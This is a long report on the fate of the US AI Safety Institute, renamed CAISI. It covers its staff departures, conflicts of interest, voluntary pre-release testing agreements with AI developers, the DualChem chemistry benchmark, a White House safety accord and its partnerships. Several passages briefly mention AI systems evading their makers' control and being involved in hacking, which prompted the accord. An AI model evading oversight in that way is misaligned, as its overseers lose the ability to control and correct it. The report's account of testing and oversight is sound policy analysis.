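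Borrowing staff is one way around the pay scale. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university or other outside body can lend an employee to the government, and Reich's salary cost the institute nothing. But the loans end, often just as the borrowed person has learned the job. The Institute for Progress considers such arrangements a stopgap.

The center also requires employees to be US citizens, which rules out foreign researchers even if they already work for American AI companies. This is understandable for an office that handles unreleased models and works with intelligence agencies. Weekday listed at least one job, leading work on chemical and biological security, as requiring a high-level security clearance, which can take many months to get.

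Work is also in person, in Washington or downtown San Francisco, although NIST says "some forms of engagement" may be more flexible. The San Francisco office is useful for a testing body because OpenAI and Anthropic are based in the city and many possible recruits live nearby. It also puts the center's staff near the employers most likely to hire them away. A researcher who lives elsewhere has to move for a job with a salary ceiling, at a center whose budget may change every year.

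Frazier's warning about job security has held up better than the forecasts of mass dismissals. He expected AI experts who had considered government work to have second thoughts after seeing how the administration treated new employees. A recruit to the center in 2026 would have started on probation, as the institute's staff were in February 2025. That April, the White House removed a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, which is unlikely to have reassured candidates from the AI companies.

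## Where did the people who left go?

Former institute staff now work at AI companies, a research nonprofit, a university, a think tank and another federal agency. Five of the seven people who led the institute in 2024 have a known next job. Of those five, only former director Elizabeth Kelly works for a company that builds frontier models. Paul Christiano, the former head of AI safety, sits on the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI.

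### The leaders of 2024

In April 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced five additions to a leadership team that already included Kelly and Elham Tabassi. This is what happened to all seven:

| Person | Role at the institute | Left | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | February 2025 | Anthropic |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer | By March 2025 | Brookings Institution |
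| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | By August 2026, but still advises NIST | Alignment Research Center; OpenAI Foundation board |
| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | Date unknown | University of Southern California, then the National Science Foundation |
| Mara Quintero Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Unknown | Unknown |
| Rob Reich | Senior adviser | 17 January 2025 | Stanford University |
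| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | Unknown | Unknown |

Kelly is Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, according to *Elizabeth Kelly*, a profile published by Concordia, a nonprofit that hosts policy summits. A page from Anthropic would be better evidence, but people usually supply such profiles themselves. Her title suggests that she works on useful applications of the company's models rather than testing them for dangers.

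Brookings (2025) announced on 30 January that Tabassi would direct its program on AI and emerging technology from 10 March. She had spent more than 25 years in the civil service under presidents of both parties, and was the lead author of NIST's voluntary guide to managing AI risks. The announcement came ten days after Trump's inauguration, and think tanks rarely fill such a post that quickly, so she had probably begun discussing the job before he took office.

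Russell and Reich were both on loan from universities, so the institute would have lost them eventually under any president. Russell, an anthropologist, wrote the institute's strategic vision, which it published in May 2024. He went back to the University of Southern California to run the AI division of its Information Sciences Institute (ISI). The university has since lent him to the government again to lead the National Science Foundation's X-Labs initiative, according to ISI's *Adam Russell*.

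Reich is a professor at Stanford, whose *Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies* lists his time in government as public service leave. He planned to resume full faculty duties in September 2025. The announcement of a joint talk by the two men, *Inside the Guardrails*, presents such loans as a model for moving expertise between universities and government.

The other two leaders are harder to trace. NIST's page *Mara Quintero Campbell* still lists her acting post under the institute's old name. The OECD's profile *Mark Latonero* lists the White House job he held before joining the institute. Either could still work for the government.

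### Two policy officials

Conrad Stosz came to the institute from the White House budget office, where he was director of AI. MeriTalk reported that he arrived on a temporary assignment in April 2024 and became the permanent head of policy that August. He later served as acting director. Since leaving, he has worked on independent testing of AI systems, but his current employer is unconfirmed.

Christina Knight worked on AI policy for Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, before becoming a senior policy adviser at the institute. By June 2025 she was leading work on safety and evaluations at Scale AI, according to *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025). Scale AI supplies training data to AI developers and tests their models. Stanford Law School's *Christina Q. Knight* adds that she works on red-teaming.

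Adding Stosz and Knight to the seven leaders makes nine people. Sorted by main job, they divide as follows:

| Destination | Number | People |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 2 | Kelly, Knight |
| Nonprofits | 1 | Christiano |
| Universities and think tanks | 2 | Reich, Tabassi |
| Government | 1 | Russell |
| Unknown or unconfirmed | 3 | Campbell, Latonero, Stosz |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Scale AI supplies the leading developers more than it competes with them, so a stricter count would put one person at an AI developer. Russell still works for a university. Christiano has ties to a nonprofit, a developer and the government.

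The nine are also unrepresentative of the others who left. Senior officials and policy specialists get press releases and speaker profiles when they change jobs, but an engineer who built tests for the institute can join a company without any public notice. Christiano is the only person in the table whose main job was testing models. AI companies most want people with that experience, so the share of all leavers who went to industry could be much higher than two in six.

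### Paul Christiano, from 2024 to 2026

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, working on how to make AI systems do what people intend. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR, an independent evaluator.

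Christiano's appointment to the institute was contentious before it was official. In March 2024, VentureBeat, citing at least two anonymous sources, reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over it. They reportedly feared that the institute's objectivity would be compromised by his ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and has put much of its money into AI risk. In April, Ars Technica found no NIST employee who had publicly considered resigning. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists thought Christiano was well qualified for some of the institute's tasks.

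The Commerce Department appointed him that April to design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for capabilities that could threaten national security. When he joined the government, he left Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. He was still at NIST a year after the institute became CAISI.

In August 2026, he returned to ARC as executive director. He said he would spend most of the next six months on its research, which tries to explain how a neural network's internal computations produce its behavior and to use those explanations to detect and correct dangerous goals. He gave the project about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious aims before AI makes human researchers obsolete. He described the move as a bet on neglected research and did not criticize the center. He also said he would keep advising governments and AI developers part-time.

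A month later, on 9 September, OpenAI announced his new board seat. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation specified that he is a full member of its board but only a non-voting observer on the company's. However, the foundation controls the company, and he also joined the committee that oversees safety and security practices at both.

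Accounts of his position at NIST also differ. Axios described his work for the center in the past tense, but the foundation called him a current senior technical adviser there. The most likely explanation is that he gave up his job as head of AI safety and kept an advisory role.

Christiano explained his decision the same day in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to bring the risk down to an acceptable level, and that OpenAI could reduce it considerably if it acted well. He wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behavior and results they can verify.

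### Conflicts of interest

His appointment revived a wider complaint about AI companies hiring officials. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) counted it among several such hires. Dean Ball, who helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan, had joined OpenAI in July. Anthropic had appointed to its board Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, and former British prime minister Rishi Sunak was advising the company. Critics suspect that the companies, which have also increased their political donations, are buying influence over regulation. Some academics worry that industry is absorbing the experts whom governments and universities need.

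Although the center is not a regulator, its findings are valuable to developers. Reich pointed out that government testing lets companies say someone else has evaluated their models and may help protect them from liability. He worried that the public would mistake the institute's narrow tests for a safety certificate. An official who hoped to work for a developer would therefore have a reason to be lenient with it.

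Kelly's move raises this question most directly. Under her leadership the institute reached testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, as Insurance Journal reported when she left, and she later went to work for Anthropic. There is no public evidence that she favored the company, but the public sees little of what passes between a developer and its government testers, so outsiders could not easily tell if an official had favored one.

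Christiano's situation is unusual because he holds both positions at the same time. The foundation responded to the concern in a footnote to its announcement, which says that as an adviser at NIST, he will recuse himself from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations." That wording also covers evaluations of other companies' models. Financial News described the recusal more narrowly, as applying to government work related to OpenAI, including evaluations.

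The second part matters because if he could still evaluate a new Anthropic or Google model, he might learn a competitor's secrets before the model is released, and OpenAI would benefit from a harsh report. The first part was probably required, since federal ethics law generally bars officials from matters that affect the finances of an organization on whose board they sit.

The recusal leaves two gaps. The announcement does not define "OpenAI-related", and much of the center's other work affects OpenAI along with its competitors. Guidance on securing AI agents, for example, could impose costs on every company that sells them. He will also still know what he learned in more than two years of government testing, some of it on models from OpenAI's competitors. Confidentiality rules may stop him from sharing it, but the footnote does not mention them.

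The arrangement is still a serious response to the most obvious conflict of interest, and Christiano's public criticism of the industry makes him an unlikely lobbyist. The drawback for the government is that the center can no longer ask him for advice on model evaluations, the work it hired him to do, though it can still consult him on other subjects.

### Did the government lose the skills?

The dismissals of early 2025 largely missed the institute, which Fortune (2025) had called "effectively done for" before they happened, but its leadership did turn over. None of the seven leaders of 2024 is known to be working full-time at the center now, and Stosz, who might have provided continuity on policy, has also left. These departures could be read as draining the government of skill.

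Kelly, Reich and Tabassi had all left their posts by March 2025, before Lutnick recast the institute as CAISI, so his new mandate cannot have caused their departures. The change of president may have contributed.

Most of the seven people who left were not testers. Kelly was an economic adviser, Reich is a philosopher and Russell is an anthropologist. When they left, the office lost connections and experience in running it, but its ability to test a model for hacking skills depended mainly on other people. Losing Tabassi's expertise in measurement was more serious, although she had served NIST's whole AI program and the agency has other measurement scientists. Christiano's departure did the most direct damage to testing, and it came fourteen months after the institute became CAISI.

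There has also been some movement in the other direction. Russell is back in government at another agency. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to lead the center before picking Chris Fall instead, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal AI Safety Org*.

### Did they take its methods with them?

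More hopefully, former staff may have taken the institute's methods to places that still use them. Knight's move to Scale AI fits this reading best. Before the institute became CAISI, Scale had signed an agreement with it to act as an independent evaluator. The government would help create the tests and Scale would run them, so that developers of any size could have their models tested without waiting for a small federal office. Developers could choose whether to share their results with the institute.

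A former institute adviser now leads safety evaluations at Scale, so some knowledge probably transferred with her. But she worked on policy at the institute, and the agreement was between the two organizations and did not depend on her. Scale was also promoting its own services when it argued that governments would otherwise have to build expensive testing facilities. Another weakness is that developers can withhold results, so officials may never hear about the worst ones.

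Stosz has helped build up testing outside government. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote with many others, calls for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies. This is a broader task than the institute's because an auditor would examine how a company operates as well as what its models can do. He also spoke at the launch of the AI Evaluator Forum, which planned to release a new standard for independent evaluations. The other speakers came from organizations with their own testing expertise, such as METR, the RAND Corporation and SecureBio, so the standard cannot simply be credited to the institute.

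The chief executive of Transluce, a nonprofit that studies and tests AI models, also spoke at the forum. Transluce said in a job advertisement that it has contracts, grants or support relationships with government evaluators including the center, the UK institute and the European Union's AI Office. Methods can therefore pass between the center and outside testers without anyone changing jobs.

The evidence for this second reading is mostly about people and ideas. Former staff have promoted independent testing, and at least one leads such work, but none of these examples shows an outside group reusing a particular test because a former employee brought it. The clearest later use of the institute's own tests is inside the government, in the center's work on agent hijacking.

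## What became of the testing agreements with AI developers?

The center has more testing agreements than the institute had. The institute signed two in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The center renegotiated both, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. All five are voluntary. NIST announced them without releasing their text, so the public knows the terms only from short summaries.

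### The agreements of August 2024

The institute signed a separate memorandum of understanding with each company. Such a document records what two parties intend to do together but is not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so neither side could sue the other for ignoring it.

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says the institute would receive major new models from each company before and after their public release, which was the main term of the agreements. Early access lets testers warn a developer while it can still change the model. Later access is useful because developers keep updating their models and users find unforeseen ways to misuse them.

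The two sides also planned joint research on measuring models' capabilities and risks, and on reducing those risks. The institute would work closely with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The agreements went further than the voluntary commitments 16 companies had already made to the Biden administration. FedScoop noted that the new agreements let the government review the models themselves.

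NIST's announcement mentions no duty to hold back a model until the institute had finished testing it, fix the problems testers found, or publish the results. It also doesn't explain which models count as major or how long before a release the institute would get them. The memorandums may cover some of these points, but they weren't legally binding, so they could not have forced a developer to delay a release.

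The companies had their own reasons to sign. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a statement quoted by SC Magazine that it was important for such testing to happen "at the national level". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) reported that the agreements came amid a growing push for regulation, including a controversial AI bill in California, which the state's governor vetoed a month later. Altman's statement did not mention the bill, but a company that might face different rules in different states would naturally prefer a single federal tester.

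### What the renegotiation changed

The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in effect after President Trump took office. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* said that the center had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. MeriTalk identified those partnerships as the two agreements from 2024.

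NIST did not say when the center settled the new terms. The Action Plan came out on 23 July 2025, so the center probably settled them between that date and 5 May 2026, when it announced them.

No one outside can compare the old and new texts. The two announcements do describe the agreements differently, though:

| | Announcement of August 2024 | Announcement of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Safety research and testing across a range of risks | National-security testing, and a clear view of international AI competition |
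| Access | Before and after release | Before and after release |
| Joint research | Evaluating capabilities and safety risks; reducing the risks | Assessing capabilities; improving AI security |
| Models with weaker safeguards | Not mentioned | Developers frequently provide them |
| Classified testing | Not mentioned | Supported |
| Other US agencies | Not mentioned | Their evaluators may take part |
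| The UK institute | Helps with feedback to the companies | Not mentioned |

The narrower purpose follows from the center's new mandate. The other differences are harder to interpret because press releases omit details. NIST says developers frequently provide models with reduced safeguards, but the agreements may not require this, and the institute could have had such models in 2024 without announcing it. Support for classified testing seems more likely to be new, since NIST lists it as a feature of the agreements. It allows the center to use test questions that the government could not show to a company's ordinary staff.

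The announcements agree on access, the term that matters most to a testing body. The center kept the right to request models before their public release, whatever it gave up in the renegotiation.

### From two developers to five

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed on 5 May 2026 to pre-deployment evaluations and to what NIST calls targeted research. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Chris Fall, its new director, said the agreements would help it "scale our work in the public interest at a critical moment."

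These agreements came in the same spring as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, the models whose hacking abilities led the White House to look for a response. NIST does not link the agreements to the models, but the administration's interest in early access grew quickly in those weeks. On 2 June, Trump signed an order that asks companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing. It also tells agencies to develop standardized tests, called benchmarks, to measure what AI can do in cyberattacks.

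Under the order, companies can let the government have a model for up to 30 days. Accounts differ on when that period ends. According to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), it ends at the model's public release. According to Stanciuc's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026), it ends when the developer gives the model to "trusted partners". Under the second reading, a developer that first gives a model to selected customers would have to submit it earlier, and the government would see it before anyone else outside the company.

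An earlier draft of the executive order reportedly allowed a review of up to 90 days, while industry insiders wanted about two weeks, according to Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. Officials took care to avoid anything that resembled licensing. Trump had put off signing the order in May because he disliked parts of the proposal and did not want to slow American companies in their competition with China.

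The White House then wrote a framework for these reviews. It was ready by 4 August, when officials met AI companies to discuss it (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*). It was still not public on 9 September, when ARI and other advocates wrote to Trump asking for its release (ARI, 2026). They objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models.

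It is reasonable to keep test questions secret, since they soon stop being useful once published, but that does not explain why the rules of the process should be secret too. Until the White House publishes those rules, outsiders cannot tell whether the framework relies on the center's agreements or sets up a separate way to test models.

Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement in late June 2026. The administration had been pressing the company by email to submit its most capable models, according to New York Times reporting that Stanciuc relayed. A deal seemed close. The headline of Hale (2026), *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, came from a statement about Meta joining the reviews. It is unclear whether Meta has signed since then.

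Amazon and Nvidia also build models, but neither they nor any Chinese developers appear in NIST's two announcements. The center can download many Chinese models and test them without permission, and it could do the same with any model whose weights Meta publishes. But those tests would come after the release, too late for the findings to change what the public receives.

### How a test works

The center does not publish a procedure, but NIST's descriptions and the June order give the outline of a test:

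1. The developer tells the center that a new model is coming. The Partnerships and Frontier Assessment teams handle the contact. Under the June order the government may have up to 30 days, so the testers need to have most of their tests ready before the model arrives.
2. The center gets access. Developers often supply a version with reduced or removed safeguards, so that refusals do not hide its abilities.
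3. Specialists run the tests, mostly on subjects such as hacking, chemistry and biology. Evaluators from other agencies may join them, and they can move to a classified setting if the questions themselves are secret.
4. The center reports to the developer, which can use the findings to improve the model. Officials elsewhere learn of the results too, partly through a taskforce of federal agencies that the center convenes.
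5. The developer decides what to do. It can strengthen the safeguards, limit who gets the model, postpone the release or go ahead unchanged. The center may test the model again once it is public.

One weakness of the testing agreements is that the developer chooses when to give notice and which version to hand over, and the center may learn little about the final version by testing an early one. Another is that the center could not stop a release, though an official who received an alarming report could try to persuade the company or raise the matter with the White House.

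### Scale AI and the chemistry benchmark

The institute's agreement with Scale AI, a data and testing company, took a different form and led to a finished product. The two sides announced it in February 2025, the month the institute lost its director and NIST was planning mass dismissals.

The agreement is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the usual legal form for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. The laboratory can contribute staff and facilities but cannot pay the partner. This arrangement suits the center's budget if the partner has its own reasons to do the work.

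Scale proposed the benchmark partnership with CAISI, Max Fenkell, the company's head of policy, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). He said Scale knew how to build good tests, and the government understood the risks and could bring the right people together. Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry.

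The result, DualChem, appeared on 28 October 2026. It is a benchmark of 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Its name refers to dual-use knowledge, which can serve good or harmful ends.

Earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, while DualChem uses realistic questions whose purpose is ambiguous. These test a model's safeguards harder, because a person with bad intentions has good reason to sound like an ordinary chemist. Scale also wanted to study "uplift", the help a model gives a novice beyond what that person already knows.

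Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best ones about two-thirds. The models often rated a question's danger differently than the experts did. Even when a model identified that a question might be dual-use, it usually answered. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, found this the most surprising result.

A high accuracy score means that the model knows more chemistry that someone could misuse, so it is not good news about safety. It is not necessarily bad news either, because most people who ask such questions are doing legitimate work, and a model that refused them all would be useless to them. More troubling, Sehwag's team found no tendency for models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, although one would expect it.

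DualChem is a limited measure of uplift because a model that answers a question correctly may not be able to get a novice through a laboratory task, where much can go wrong that no written answer covers. To measure uplift directly, researchers would have to compare people who use a model with people who do not.

Scale keeps the questions secret so that developers cannot train their models on them, deliberately or by accident. Fenkell argued that governments need private tests for this reason. The argument is sound, but secrecy prevents outside chemists from checking the questions. It also requires Scale to keep the test separate from its business of selling training data to the developers whose models it tests.

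The agreement outlasted the institute's first director, the institute's recasting and its second change of name, and it produced something the government can use. Few other projects can be traced so clearly across the whole period. But the work was slow, and twenty months passed before the first benchmark appeared. Developers released several generations of models in that time.

It is less clear what happened to the plan for Scale to test developers' models itself. Fenkell would not discuss other work with the center in detail. He did say that Scale could build similar tests in any field the government cared about, leaving officials to analyze the results and make policy. He was describing a service his company would like to provide, but this arrangement could plausibly help a small office cover more subjects than its own staff can.

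### Why developers keep cooperating

OpenAI and Anthropic could have dropped their testing agreements without legal consequences when Trump repealed Biden's order. They accepted new terms instead, and three competitors later joined them, so the companies must have reasons other than legal obligation for taking part.

One reason for developers to cooperate is that the government has knowledge they cannot buy. A developer can hire virologists and hackers, but it cannot hire people to give it classified information about what hostile states are attempting or which steps in making a weapon are difficult. Testing in classified settings gives companies some benefit from that knowledge, even if they are told only that a model has a dangerous capability. This reason to cooperate would remain after a change of president, but it depends on the center keeping specialists and close ties with the security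 agencies.

Companies also have commercial and political motives for taking part. A developer that wants to avoid stricter rules gains from a voluntary system that seems to work. ABC News reported that OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. Companies can also face pressure from the government, and Stanciuc called the reviews voluntary "at least in name". Meta stood out once its main rivals had signed, and the administration wrote to it repeatedly.

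This kind of pressure can bring in a reluctant company faster than an appeal to public spirit, but it can also end quickly. Trump delayed his own order over its possible effect on competition with China, and after a future dispute he could decide that even a 30-day review is too long. Companies might then formally keep the agreements but give the center less time with each model or a less complete version of it.

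The terms of the agreements are secret and CAISI has stopped publishing its evaluations, so outsiders cannot see how early it gets models or how much it is allowed to do with them. The number of signatories is therefore a poor guide to the quality of its access. The dispute over 90, 30 or 14 days suggests that developers accept testing more readily than delay.

### The White House accord of September 2026

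Trump sought a broader promise from the industry on 29 September 2026, after reports of AI systems evading their makers' control. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed it at the White House. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call it "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", while Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and sees it as a decision to stay with self-regulation.

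Each company is to adopt internal safety controls, form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an independent external auditor and have a committee of its board review the results. The controls include protections against unintended access to computer systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to its text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

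Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports mixed reactions to the accord. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw a balance between regulation and the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith when AI systems had recently been involved in hacking incidents. The article adds that companies were already doing some of what the accord covers or had promised to.

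The accord originally had no deadlines, and in early November the administration had still not explained how it would monitor compliance. It has since partly filled that gap. The companies met Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives them as follows:

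| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal safety team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls; aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

The commitments remain voluntary, and no date binds the auditors to finish their work.

The accord and the center's agreements cover different sets of companies:

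| Company | Testing agreement with the center | Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Since 2024, later renegotiated | Signed |
| Google, xAI | Since May 2026 | Signed |
| Microsoft | Since May 2026 | Did not sign |
| Meta | None as of late June 2026 | Signed |
| Nvidia | None announced in 2024 or May 2026 | Signed |

In principle, the accord also adds a check that the center's agreements lack. The center examines what a model can do, while the accord's auditors are to check whether a company's controls work. That is closer to what Conrad Stosz and other supporters of auditing have called for since he left the institute. A company could pass one check and fail the other, for example if its model has no alarming abilities but is badly guarded.

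In practice, the accord mostly leaves the center out. None of the dated commitments gives the center any part in choosing the auditors, setting their methods or receiving their reports. Because the companies hire the auditors, an auditor that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient. A government tester doesn't have that incentive because it has no fee at stake. Meta could also fully comply with the accord without ever giving the center a model.

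Each company must have minimum standards for its own controls by 31 January. Six companies working separately may well write six different standards, and an auditor can only report whether a company met the one it chose. CAISI already has the task of helping industry write common standards, and it could still propose one for the auditors to use, but the White House has not publicly asked it to so far.

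## What became of the consortium, the government taskforce and the international network?

All three partnerships still exist. The federal taskforce that tests models for national-security risks has kept its name, purpose and founding members. The international network of government testing bodies has a new name and a British coordinator, and the United States is still a member. The consortium of companies, universities and civil-society groups went quiet after 2024 and now lists about 100 fewer members. The center also has a new partner, the agency that buys technology for the rest of the government.

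### The consortium

NIST announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023 so that outside organizations could help it write guidelines and develop ways to measure AI. The consortium started work early in 2024 with more than 200 members. The first member list, which NIST (2024) published that February, included Amazon, Anthropic and Apple, as well as small consultancies, universities and a labor-union institute. Each member signs a cooperative research agreement (CRADA), as Scale AI did for its chemistry benchmark.

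During 2024 the members worked on five subjects: managing the risks of generative AI, AI-generated content, evaluations, red-teaming, and the safety and security of models. They first met in person that December, at the University of Maryland. By then they numbered more than 290, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*. Members presented a template for organizations to report voluntarily how they manage AI risks. They also presented lessons on testing whether models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, and an assessment of the safeguards on models that companies offer as online services. This work was mostly preparation for later guidance.

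NIST expected to admit new members in 2025 but did not invite them until 29 May 2026. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* called the invitation the first news of the group in some time. It added that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments. NIST had published an account of the Maryland meeting, but the description is fair for the seventeen months after it.

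Reports in March 2025 said that NIST had given consortium members a revised research agreement without the earlier references to AI safety and fairness. The exact wording is unconfirmed, but later evidence fits the reports. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) said that April that Trump's directive to remove "ideological bias" from AI had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners. By June, NIST's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) was calling the group "an AI R&D consortium", a year before its name officially changed. The NIST page for applicants now lists eleven kinds of expertise that members can offer, including security vulnerabilities, economic analysis and psychometrics, but not safety or fairness.

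The group is now the NIST AI Consortium. NIST says it will continue some earlier work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the use of American AI. Six task groups are to do the work:

- draft standards for testing AI systems, which private standards bodies would then complete;
- tools for assessing the risks and effects of AI;
- gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation;
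- bias, misinformation, leaks and faulty reasoning in language models, with a view to their use in intelligence analysis;
- templates for documenting datasets, models and tests;
- chemical and biological security.

Bias and misinformation therefore remain on the agenda, though for a much narrower purpose than protecting the public from unfair systems. NIST says it is "restarting" the last group, so work on one of the institute's main subjects had stopped at some point. NIST's statements about the rest of the consortium conflict, and the later one is easier to believe because it is less flattering to NIST. The formal notice in May 2026, NIST (2026), called the research "ongoing". Two months later, NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* said activities were expected to "resume in earnest in August 2026".

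Many members have disappeared from the list. The version NIST updated on 20 October 2026 has about 190 entries, and a few universities appear more than once. Only seven of the 22 organizations listed under the letter A in February 2024 remain. Accenture, the chipmaker AMD and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence are among those missing.

NIST does not explain the drop. The most likely cause is paperwork, because existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the consortium's new direction, and NIST still counted more than 290 members in March 2026. Some organizations may have refused to sign, and others may have lost interest or not finished the process.

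There is little sign that groups concerned with safety or fairness have left in protest. The Center for AI Safety, the evaluator METR, Black in AI and the National Fair Housing Alliance are still members. The five developers that have testing agreements with CAISI also remain, along with Meta, Amazon and Nvidia.

Outsiders may find it hard to learn what the members do next. The amended agreement gives members a short approved statement about their participation and bars them from saying more in public, though they may repost NIST's announcements. They must send NIST the draft of any op-ed for clearance. Some limits are sensible, since a company could otherwise advertise its membership as a government endorsement, but these go further than preventing that and also cover universities and advocacy groups that have nothing to sell.

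### The TRAINS taskforce

The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce combines expertise that no single agency has, such as the Energy Department's knowledge of nuclear weapons and the National Security Agency's (NSA) knowledge of hacking. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, from 20 November 2024, announced that the institute would chair the taskforce. The other members were to contribute experts and equipment, help develop new tests, and take part in joint risk assessments and red-teaming. The subjects included biological security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

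NIST has described the membership three times:

| Date | Members |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | The institute (chair); the Defense Department, including its digital and AI office and the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency; the National Institutes of Health |
| March 2026 | The center (chair); the same departments, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency and the National Institutes of Health |
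| May 2026 | Participants from "more than 10 agencies", without names |

NIST says the taskforce has continued to expand under the center. This may be true, but the evidence is thin. The list that NIST officials showed the agency's outside advisers in March 2026 contained no new names, and the note about more than 10 agencies followed only five weeks later. The total also depends on what counts as an agency. The founding members came from five departments but included eight agencies and offices, not counting the laboratories, so either a few new members or a different way of counting could bring the total above ten.

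Even less is known about the testing. None of these accounts names a test that the members ran together. The best evidence that the taskforce has a practical role comes from the May 2026 testing agreements. Through TRAINS, evaluators from other agencies may join the center's tests of developers' models, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*.

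The government could say how many models the taskforce has examined, or which agencies took part, while keeping the tests themselves secret. Without such facts, outsiders cannot tell whether the taskforce does much work.

### The international network

The international network began with a statement of intent at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its ten members first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They wanted to develop common ways of testing AI so that a result from one country would be meaningful in another.

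The United States was the host. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reported that the delegates pledged $11 million for research on protecting people from fraud and nonconsensual deepfakes. They had also tested a model together in several languages, the first of three joint exercises:

| Exercise | Subject | American role |
|---|---|---|
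| November 2024 | A model's performance in several languages | Among the delegations credited with the test |
| February 2025 | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages | Not named |
| July 2025 | AI agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity | Not named |

*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists nine participants in the second joint testing exercise, which Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2025), the report on the third, lists the same nine. The United States is the only founding member missing from both lists. Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the tests in the cybersecurity part of the third exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

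American testers may have helped without credit. The report introduces its list with the word "including", and Japan AISI's *共同テスト演習の評価レポートが公表されました* says that ten countries took part, although that may just be the size of the network. If the United States did stop taking part, it did so before Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI, because the second exercise dates from February 2025. By then the administration had scrapped plans to send the institute's staff to an AI summit in Paris.

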